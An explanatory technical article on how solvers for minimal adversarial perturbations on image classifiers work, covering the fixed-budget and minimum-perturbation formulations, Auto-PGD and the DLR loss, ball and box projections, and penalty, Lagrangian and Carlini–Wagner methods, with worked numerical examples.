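# How solvers for minimal adversarial perturbations work, and why they disagree

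## The two optimisation problems and why they have no easy solution

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone shifts the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts that no viewer would notice, and the neural network then labels it as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and found such a perturbation for every image they tried. Random changes do far less damage. In their tests on handwritten digits, about half were still classified correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified.

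Finding these perturbations therefore takes a directed search. An algorithm that carries out this search is called a solver, though the security literature mostly calls it an "attack". Researchers use solvers to measure how robust a network is, and not only for security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that if a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a search for the worst case may find it.

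The natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of practical size, and solvers often return different answers for the same network and image.

### Scores, perturbations and their sizes

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of n pixel values, and computes a score called a logit for each of K classes. The logits are written z₁ to z_K, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order. A perturbation δ is a list of n numbers to add to the pixel values.

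There are several ways to measure how large δ is. Take an image of three grey pixels and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4):

| Size | What it measures | Value for (0.3, 0, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line length | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

Minimising the ℓ0 or ℓ1 size tends to produce large changes in a few pixels, while minimising the ℓ∞ size tends to spread slight changes over the whole image. Numbers from different rows of the table are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary limits of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times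 the ℓ2 limit. None of these sizes perfectly measures what people see, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges.

However the perturbation is measured, the perturbed input must still be an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. This is the box constraint, written x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ. Stored images also allow only 256 levels per value, which most formulations ignore. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to those levels and, where rounding weakened a perturbation, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

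### Two ways to pose the search

The fixed-budget problem sets a largest allowed size ε, the budget, and asks for the perturbation within it that raises the classifier's loss L the most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here y is the true class and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of δ in the chosen measure. The loss is a number that grows as the network does worse on the true class. Most solvers use one of two. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the network gives to the true class:

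CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

Margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score:

m = (largest zᵢ with i ≠ y) − z_y

Margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the top score, so the highest attainable margin loss is positive whenever the budget contains an adversarial perturbation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, contrast this property with cross-entropy, which has no such threshold. With ten classes, for example, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and a rival 0.45 is wrong, at a cross-entropy of 0.92. A network that gives the true class 0.3 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine is right, at a higher cross-entropy of 1.20. Cross-entropy guarantees a wrong answer only above ln K for K classes, about 2.3 for ten, as Liang,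 Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. A solver that keeps only the point of highest cross-entropy can therefore discard a perturbation that worked.

The minimum-perturbation problem drops the budget and asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to a wrong class:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to m(x + δ) ≥ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

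This is the older of the two problems. Szegedy and colleagues stated it in 2013 in a targeted version, where the wrong class is chosen in advance. In the version above, any wrong class counts, so the solution is the smallest of the targeted solutions. Its size is the input's robustness radius. Several different perturbations can have this smallest size, so two solvers can return quite different images but the same radius.

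*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) treats both problems as ways of settling the same trade-off between a small perturbation and a confident mistake. The problems are linked exactly, because a correctly classified input withstands budget ε if and only if its robustness radius is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs still classified correctly after the solvers have searched for adversarial perturbations within that budget, and the robustness curve plots this share against ε.

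Suppose a minimum-perturbation solver returns the sizes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for five images, where 0 means the network already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.5, so one run per image gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. A fixed-budget solver run at 0.5 gives a yes-or-no answer for each image, and so only the 40% figure. It has to run again for each further point on the curve. To get a curve from AutoAttack, a widely used package of four solvers that works at one fixed budget, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines.

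The difference matters when comparing two models because their curves can cross, so the model that looks stronger at one budget may be weaker at a larger one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) included the full curve in its checklist, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise argued against reporting accuracy at a few chosen budgets.

### Why a network makes both problems hard

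With a linear classifier, the minimum-perturbation problem is easy. Suppose there are two classes and the three grey pixels from earlier are all at 0.5. The margin loss is −0.6 and rises by 1, 2 and 2 per unit increase in the first, second and third pixel. The smallest perturbation that brings the loss to zero depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, it raises every pixel by the same amount, 0.6/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.12. In ℓ1, the whole change can go into either of the two steepest pixels, and its size is 0.6/2 = 0.3. In ℓ2, it follows the gradient (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, so its size is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

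The box constraint complicates this only a little. If the second and third pixels start at 0.9, they can rise by only 0.1 each and supply 0.4 of the 0.6. The first pixel must supply the remaining 0.2, so the ℓ∞ radius rises from 0.12 to 0.2. With more classes, one repeats the calculation for each wrong class and keeps the smallest result.

This calculation is not reliable for neural networks. Many use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that such a network is piecewise linear. The calculation is exact within one piece, but the slopes change in the next, so the direction that seemed to need the smallest change to the original image may no longer be the best one. A large network has far too many pieces to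 check one by one, and solving the problem exactly is NP-hard.

Both problems are hard because they are non-convex. A minimisation problem is convex if the function is bowl-shaped and the allowed region has no dents or gaps, so that a straight line between two allowed points never leaves it. In such a problem, moving downhill leads to the best point. (For maximisation, turn the bowl over.) The fixed-budget problem has a convex allowed region when the measure is ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but its objective, the network's loss, has many separate peaks. In the minimum-perturbation problem, the objective under these measures, the size of δ, is bowl-shaped, but the allowed region is the set of misclassified inputs, which can be curved, dented and in several pieces. ℓ0 makes both problems harder because it is not convex, since the average of two perturbations that each change one pixel may change two.

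In a non-convex problem, a solver can stop at a local optimum, a point that is better than every nearby point but may be far from the best. Solvers that follow gradients, the directions of steepest change, can also stop at a stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction for improvement. According to *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), stationary points in the fixed-budget problem occur where the gradient is zero, or on the surface of the allowed ball where the gradient points straight out of it. Some stationary points are saddles, where the objective rises in one direction and falls in another, so they are not local optima.

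An image may have two regions of misclassified inputs near it, one at a distance of 0.2 and the other, in a different direction, at 0.5. If the loss at the image rises more steeply towards the farther region, a minimum-perturbation solver may go there, reach a point where no small step gives a shorter adversarial perturbation, and return 0.5. A fixed-budget solver with ε = 0.3 may move in the same direction, stop on the surface of the ball with the margin loss still negative, and return nothing. Both miss the perturbation at 0.2. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a related possibility, a local maximum inside the ball that lowers the network's confidence without changing its answer.

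Early evidence on how often this happens in practice was encouraging. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started a gradient solver from 100,000 random points around each of several digit images and several CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many distinct peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with nearly the same cross-entropy. They conjectured that no gradient-based solver would find much higher peaks, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

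That result is about how high the loss gets, and it is weaker evidence about the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Near the budget at which an image stops being robust, a slight difference in loss determines whether the network's answer changes. Three years later, Croce and Hein reported in their paper on the boundary attack that existing solvers sometimes drastically overestimated the size of the smallest perturbation.

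### What a search can prove

Anyone can easily check a successful perturbation by measuring its size, confirming that the pixels stay in the box and running the network once. A failed search is harder to interpret. There may be no adversarial perturbation within the budget, or the solver may have stopped at a poor local optimum. The search may also have failed because of gradient masking, in which adversarial perturbations exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it would require showing that no solver can succeed.

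The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that a solver returned is the found radius, and it obeys a one-sided rule:

found radius ≥ robustness radius

Every radius a solver finds is an upper bound on the true robustness radius. A robustness curve drawn from found radii therefore lies on or above the true curve at every budget, and robust accuracy measured with a fixed-budget solver is never too low. When solvers disagree, the smallest radius is the tightest bound and should be used instead of an average. If one solver returns 0.4 and another 0.3 for the same image, the robustness radius is at most 0.3. This holds only if the returned perturbation is feasible, meaning that it satisfies every constraint of the problem as stated, and some solvers do not guarantee this.

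Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, shows how far off an upper bound can be. In the original tests, it cut the success rate of existing solvers from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger solvers and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the low success rate was due to the weakness of the earlier solvers. A lower bound, a size below which no adversarial perturbation exists, requires a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder to obtain.

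### The families of solver

Projected-gradient solvers, such as PGD and its successor Auto-PGD, address the fixed-budget problem by stepping in the direction that raises the loss and moving any point that leaves the allowed region back into it. Random-search solvers, such as Square Attack, work on the same problem without gradients.

Penalty methods, including those of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner, address the minimum-perturbation problem by adding the misclassification requirement to the objective as a weighted term. Lagrangian methods do the same but adjust the weight, called a multiplier, as they run. Boundary-following methods, such as Croce and Hein's FAB, address the same problem by tracking the surface where the prediction changes and moving along it towards the original input. Adaptive-budget methods apply the projected-gradient step to the same problem and shrink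 or enlarge ε after each step, as in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021). General constrained solvers come from numerical optimisation and accept either problem; Liang and colleagues adapted one, PyGRANSO, to both.

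## Auto-PGD: gradient steps inside a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard solver for the fixed-budget problem. It starts at the original image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · s(gₖ))

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss at the current point xₖ, η is the step size, and s turns the gradient into a direction. Under ℓ∞, s keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by η. Under ℓ2, it divides the gradient by its length, so the whole point moves a distance η. The projection P then returns the nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the box constraint. (Despite the name, the solver climbs, because it maximises a loss.)

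Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5, ε is 0.03 and η is 0.02. If raising the pixel always raises the loss, PGD moves it to 0.52 and then to 0.54. The projection brings it back to 0.53, where it stays.

The step size and the projection are both easy to get wrong. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in the 2020 AutoAttack paper, sets the step size automatically. The projection causes problems mainly under ℓ1, and they addressed these in 2021.

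### Why a fixed step fails

A step can be too small to use up the budget. Ten steps of 0.01 change a value by at most 0.1, even if the budget is 0.3. In tests on cybersecurity classifiers, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found PGD weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of length ε. PGD did worst with the conventional step of 0.01 and overtook FGSM only at steps of 0.05 or more.

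PGD can also fail to settle because its step is too large. If the best change for a pixel is +0.03 and the step is 0.04, PGD moves from 0 to 0.04, returns to 0, and repeats this for the rest of the run. Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common on the surface of the ℓ∞ ball when an image is robust to perturbations within the budget. In one CIFAR-10 run, the solver began alternating between two points after 845 iterations.

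Plain PGD uses only the current gradient, so once it returns to an earlier point it must follow the same path again. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the run at the first repeated point. With a limit of 1,000 iterations per image, this removed about 90% of the iterations on four of five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth, without changing the measured robust accuracy. Stopping early does not help the solver reach a better point.

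### How APGD sets the step

APGD begins with η = 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the first step can carry a point from one side to the other. The only setting left to the user is the number of iterations. Each iteration computes the ordinary PGD point z and then mixes in part of the previous move, a device known as momentum:

z = P(xₖ + η · s(gₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

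If the last iteration raised a pixel's change from 0.02 to 0.04, and the change at z is 0.10, the new change is 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.09.

The solver reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

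- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, the first condition holds if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles that the first misses. If a run keeps making three small gains and then one large drop, exactly 75% of its steps raise the loss, yet the best loss never improves.

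After every halving, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. The long early intervals let it search the whole ball with large steps, and the short later ones refine the result. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the step has shrunk to ε/64 by iteration 93. For ε = 8/255, this is a drop from 16 grey levels to an eighth of one. The intervals lengthen with the total number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

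Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Every solver had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with margin loss. The average gain was modest. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD. APGD lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε, a size that makes PGD behave more like a random search.

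Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is stronger than PGD. In their tests on seven CIFAR models, PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 found a lower robust accuracy than APGD on five, by more than ten points on three of them. There is reason to doubt these gaps. For a 2019 model that appears in both papers, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% with APGD, but Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with APGD at the same budget and with the same loss. That is slightly lower than the 62.02% that Doldo and colleagues obtained with PGD. The difference may come from how they ran APGD, but their results do show that a well-chosen fixed step is a strong baseline.

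### Vanishing gradients and the DLR loss

No step-size rule helps if the gradient is zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight is close to 0. Under ℓ∞, where the step uses only the gradient's sign, these small weights are a problem only because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic with ten classes, p_y rounds to exactly 1 if the true class's score leads every other score by 20. The first term then disappears, and nothing left in the gradient lowers the true class's score. At a lead of 110, the other probabilities also round to 0, and the solver does not move.

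Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, so large logits don't necessarily mean that the network is robust. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy measured a robust accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the model's 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images. Croce and Hein showed that dividing this model's logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

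DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong-class logit) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, so DLR is the margin loss divided by the gap between those two logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. Margin loss also avoids the exponentials that cause the rounding trouble, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. On the 43 models, margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

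A targeted version pushes towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because t may have the third-highest score. The old denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 wherever the solver moved. AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.5 points. On the model with the oversized logits, targeted DLR lowered the measured robust accuracy to 41.16%. Untargeted DLR usually did better on handwritten digits, though.

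Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits. They divide all the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a factor, recomputed at every iteration, that minimises the worst-case rounding error. With this loss, 100 iterations of PGD came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, although AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 iterations. On the remaining model, PGD fell 7.3 points short of AutoAttack.

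Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That is plausible for the model with oversized logits, but less clear for the others, where cross-entropy was only a few points behind. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each rival class has in the gradient, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. On these 15 models, the optimal factor improved on a constant factor of 1 by at most 0.2 points.

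### Projecting onto the ball and the box

Projection is easy under ℓ∞ because each pixel has its own allowed interval, and the solver clips the pixel to it. It is harder under ℓ2 and ℓ1 because the pixels share one budget. A common shortcut is to project onto the ball and then onto the box. The result satisfies both constraints, but it may not be the nearest allowed point and may leave part of the budget unused.

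The order of projection onto the ℓ2 ball and the pixel box can change the result. With two pixels at 0.9 and 0.5, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and proposed changes of 0.6 and 0.8, projecting onto the ball first shrinks the changes to 0.3 and 0.4. The box, which caps pixels at 1, then cuts the first change to 0.1, leaving a perturbation of length 0.41. Projecting onto the box first gives changes of 0.1 and 0.5, which the ball projection shrinks to 0.098 and 0.490, for a length of 0.5. The allowed changes nearest to the proposed ones are 0.1 and 0.490, so projecting onto the box first is almost exact here. Liang and colleagues describe this box-first order for ℓ2 and claim only that it gives a feasible point.

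Even more of the budget can go unused under ℓ1. Projection onto an ℓ1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total equals ε. With a budget of 0.4 and proposed changes of 0.6 and 0.4 to the same two pixels, the ball projection subtracts 0.3 from each, leaving 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping to the box then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the total is 0.2, half the budget. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box gives 0.1 and 0.3, which uses the whole budget.

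Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed how to compute the exact projection. Each change becomes

max(0, min(proposed change − λ, room))

where "room" is the pixel's distance from the edge of the box in that direction. If the total would exceed ε with λ = 0, the solver raises λ until the total equals ε. For n pixel values the work grows as n log n, the same as for the ℓ1 ball alone. They also proved that projecting onto the ball and then the box never gives a larger ℓ1 perturbation than the exact projection and, under mild conditions, gives a strictly smaller one. Solvers that use this shortcut therefore cannot reach some of the allowed perturbations.

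The box also changes which direction is best. In an ℓ1 ball without a box, the steepest step puts the whole budget into one pixel value. The box makes this impossible at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, because no value can change by more than 1. The steepest allowed step moves the most sensitive value to its limit, then the next most sensitive, until the budget is used up. If the pixel values are random, this step changes more than 24 of them on average.

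The ℓ1 version of APGD therefore adapts the number of values it changes as well as the step size, and drops momentum. It starts by changing a fifth of the values at each step. After every 4% of the iterations, it resets that number to two-thirds of how many values the best perturbation so far has changed. If the number has hardly fallen, the solver divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it restores the initial step size of ε and restarts from the best point. The stronger variant spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest in the true ball of radius ε, projecting onto the smaller ball at each change.

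In tests with 100 iterations, this variant found the lowest robust accuracy on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. On one of them, robust accuracy was 13.1% under this variant and 19.7% under SLIDE, an older ℓ1 version of PGD. The exception was a model with masked gradients, where robust accuracy was 41.4% under APGD and 20.2% under the gradient-free Square Attack.

### From a budget to a radius

A fixed-budget solver can also estimate an image's robustness radius if it runs at several budgets. The user doubles ε until the solver succeeds (or halves it until the solver fails, if the first run succeeds) and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range, a procedure known as bisection. Here is such a search on an image whose true radius is 0.23:

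| Run | ε | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | fails | above 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | fails | above 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | succeeds | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | succeeds | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | fails | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.275 | succeeds | 0.25 to 0.275 |
| 7 | 0.2625 | succeeds | 0.25 to 0.2625 |

The search returns a radius of 0.2625. Run 5 should have succeeded, but the solver stopped at a poor local optimum, and the search never returned to the part of the range that contains the true radius. Only the upper end of the final range is therefore a valid bound on the true radius. The search also takes a lot of computation. Each APGD iteration uses two queries, one forward and one backward pass through the network, so seven runs of 100 iterations use 1,400 queries for one image.

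APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, adjusts the radius within a single run. It treats the network as linear to set the initial radius, dividing the margin to be closed by the size of the gradient in the appropriate norm. After each iteration, if the network misclassifies the current point, APGD-min shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. If not, it enlarges the radius. These adjustments get smaller over the run, following a cosine curve, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, the solver can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example, whereas APGD restarts from the point of highest loss. The ℓ1 version keeps the exact projection and the adaptive number of changed values.

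A failure now wastes one iteration instead of a whole run, and the radius can still shrink later. One run is often not enough, though. Scionis and colleagues divided 12,000 queries per image among several solvers according to how much each improved the joint result. APGD-min received 9,000 under ℓ1, 7,500 under ℓ∞ and 2,900 under ℓ2. Under ℓ1, 7,000 of its queries went to restarts from random points.

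### Changing the loss during a run

Two recent variants keep the fixed budget but switch losses partway through. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weakness of cross-entropy noted earlier, that it can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Liu, Hu and colleagues observed this with two perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image.

The SDM solver works in stages. The first lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages widen the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class while suppressing other classes one after another, so that probability concentrates on a single wrong class. A 1,000-iteration run has five cycles, each with five stages of 40 steps. Across five defences, two datasets and two norms, SDM fooled the models on 2.80 percentage points more images than APGD with cross-entropy, and on 1.57 points more than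 APGD with DLR.

Both of these APGD versions were untargeted, and targeting can bring a gain of similar size. Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran both kinds on twelve models in their April 2026 conference paper, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Robust accuracy was 0.2 to 2.2 points lower under targeted APGD than under untargeted APGD with DLR. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for SDM by substituting it for APGD inside AutoAttack, which already includes targeted runs. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average error rate by 1.18 points, with larger gains under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

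Al-Najjar and Jelasity wanted an attack as strong as targeted APGD but as fast as an untargeted run. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and DLR after that. Since the first step is 2ε long, that gradient strongly affects where the search begins. A refined variant, A+, adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 68.23% under untargeted APGD with DLR, 67.67% under the simple variant and 67.44% under A+, with each attack taking about 275 seconds. Targeted APGD reached 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on eleven of the twelve models, and within 0.7 on the twelfth. Using DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards did worse than DLR alone on all eight models where they tried it.

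The benefit of A+ is mostly speed. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran A+ together with targeted APGD and kept the better result for each image, robust accuracy was at most 0.12 points lower than with targeted APGD alone.

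## Penalty and Lagrangian methods

APGD keeps its search inside the allowed region by projecting every point back into it. In the minimum-perturbation problem, projection would mean moving to the nearest misclassified image, which is what the solver is trying to find. Penalty and Lagrangian methods instead let the search pass through points that break the constraint and add a penalty for breaking it. This leaves an ordinary minimisation that gradient descent can handle, but a person or a rule has to set the size of the penalty.

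### Turning a constraint into a cost

Minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1 shows the main options. The solution is x = 1, but without the constraint it would be x = 0.

A hinge penalty charges in proportion to the violation, with a weight c:

minimise x² + c · max(0, 1 − x)

For x below 1, the slope of this function is 2x − c, so the minimum is at x = c/2 when the weight c is less than 2. A weight of 1 gives x = 0.5 and a weight of 1.5 gives x = 0.75, both of which violate the constraint. Once c reaches 2, the minimum is at exactly x = 1 and stays there however large c becomes.

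Gradient descent may still perform poorly with a large weight, because the slope changes abruptly at x = 1. With c = 100 and a step size of 0.1, the first step moves x from 0 to 10. Each later step shrinks x by a fifth until it goes from 1.07 to 0.86, and the penalty then pushes it back out to 10.7.

A quadratic penalty is smooth:

minimise x² + (μ/2)(1 − x)²

Its minimum is at μ/(2 + μ), which is 0.5 for μ = 2, 0.9 for μ = 18 and 0.99 for μ = 198. It never reaches 1, because the penalty's slope is zero there while x² still has a slope of 2. Raising μ also makes the function curve more sharply, and at μ = 198 gradient descent diverges with any step size above 0.01. With many variables, the function curves this sharply only across the constraint's boundary, so steps short enough to avoid divergence make very slow progress along the boundary, a problem called ill-conditioning.

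An augmented Lagrangian combines the quadratic penalty with a linear term, whose weight λ is the multiplier:

minimise x² + λ(1 − x) + (μ/2)(1 − x)²

After each minimisation, the method adds μ(1 − x) to λ, or sets λ to 0 if the result would be negative. Here are the first four rounds with μ = 2:

| Round | λ | Minimum x | Violation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
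| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 1.875 |

The violation halves each round, so x converges to 1 and λ to 2, even though μ never changes. With μ = 18, the violation would shrink tenfold each round. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the method's advantage over the quadratic penalty is that the violation goes to zero quickly without an extreme penalty weight, which eases the ill-conditioning.

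The limit of 2 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier. It equals the slope of x² at the solution and is also the smallest hinge weight that works. A plain Lagrangian method leaves out the quadratic term and adjusts only λ, which is enough to find the minimum of a convex function like this one.

### The Carlini–Wagner solver

Szegedy and colleagues' original solver minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class, and searched over c. Carlini and Wagner moved the weight to the other term and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge on the logits. For a target class t, their ℓ2 solver minimises

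‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, (largest zᵢ with i ≠ t) − z_t)

The second term is zero once the target class has the top score. (An optional setting makes the solver continue until the target leads by a chosen margin, which produces larger perturbations with more confident errors.)

The linear classifier from the first section shows why c must be large enough. It had a gap of 0.6 to close and a steepest slope of 3, so its ℓ2 radius was 0.2. The penalised minimum has size 1.5c until it reaches 0.2, at c ≈ 0.133. With c = 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.15 and does not fool the classifier.

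For a linear classifier, the smallest sufficient weight is twice the radius divided by the slope, so an image with ten times the radius and a tenth of the slope needs a hundred times the weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) notes that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

The loss also affects whether one weight works for a whole run. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen targets, the average ℓ2 size was 3.47 with the logit hinge and 4.35 with cross-entropy. A loss that required a target probability of at least 0.5 succeeded only 55% of the time and needed an average weight of about a million. The target's probability barely changes near the original image, so the weight must be huge for the search to start. The gradient then grows exponentially, and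 the same weight overwhelms the distance term. The logit hinge avoids this problem because the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the image and the adversarial example.

#### The box constraint

Clipping pixels after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, since it moves the point without their taking account of the change. Clipping inside the objective has another drawback. Once a pixel is well outside the box, its gradient is zero and nothing brings it back. Carlini and Wagner therefore write each pixel as

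pixel = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1.

This substitution slows down pixels near the edge of the box. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.5 about 25 times as far as a pixel at 0.99. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so implementations rescale slightly; the one in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) multiplies by a constant before inverting the tanh. In the tests with random targets, the substitution had no advantage over plain projection. With the logit hinge, the average perturbation size was 3.47 with the tanh substitution, 3.41 with clipping after each step (plain projection) and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

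#### The search for the weight

Carlini and Wagner tried weights from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The solver rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1. It always succeeded with weights above 1, but the perturbations grew.

A large weight did not move the minimum in the one-variable example, nor does it for the linear classifier. With a neural network, the problem is the path gradient descent takes. When c is large, the distance term has little effect on the early steps, which move towards whichever misclassified region is easiest to reach. Inside that region, the hinge is zero and the distance term pulls the point back towards the original image, but only as far as the region's edge. The solver can therefore miss a nearer region, as in the first section's example.

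The solver therefore uses a modified bisection to find the smallest weight that produces an adversarial example. For 70% of images, the perturbation at that weight was within 5% of the smallest the solver found at any weight, and for 98% it was within 30%. These figures compare the solver's own results, so they do not measure the distance to the true minimum. To reduce the risk of poor local optima, the solver can also restart from random points no farther from the image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

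Liang and colleagues warn that penalty methods do not guarantee a feasible solution. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version mostly avoids this problem by storing a perturbation only if the misclassification term is zero and the perturbation is smaller than every earlier successful one. If no weight works, the search fails but does not report a misleadingly small radius.

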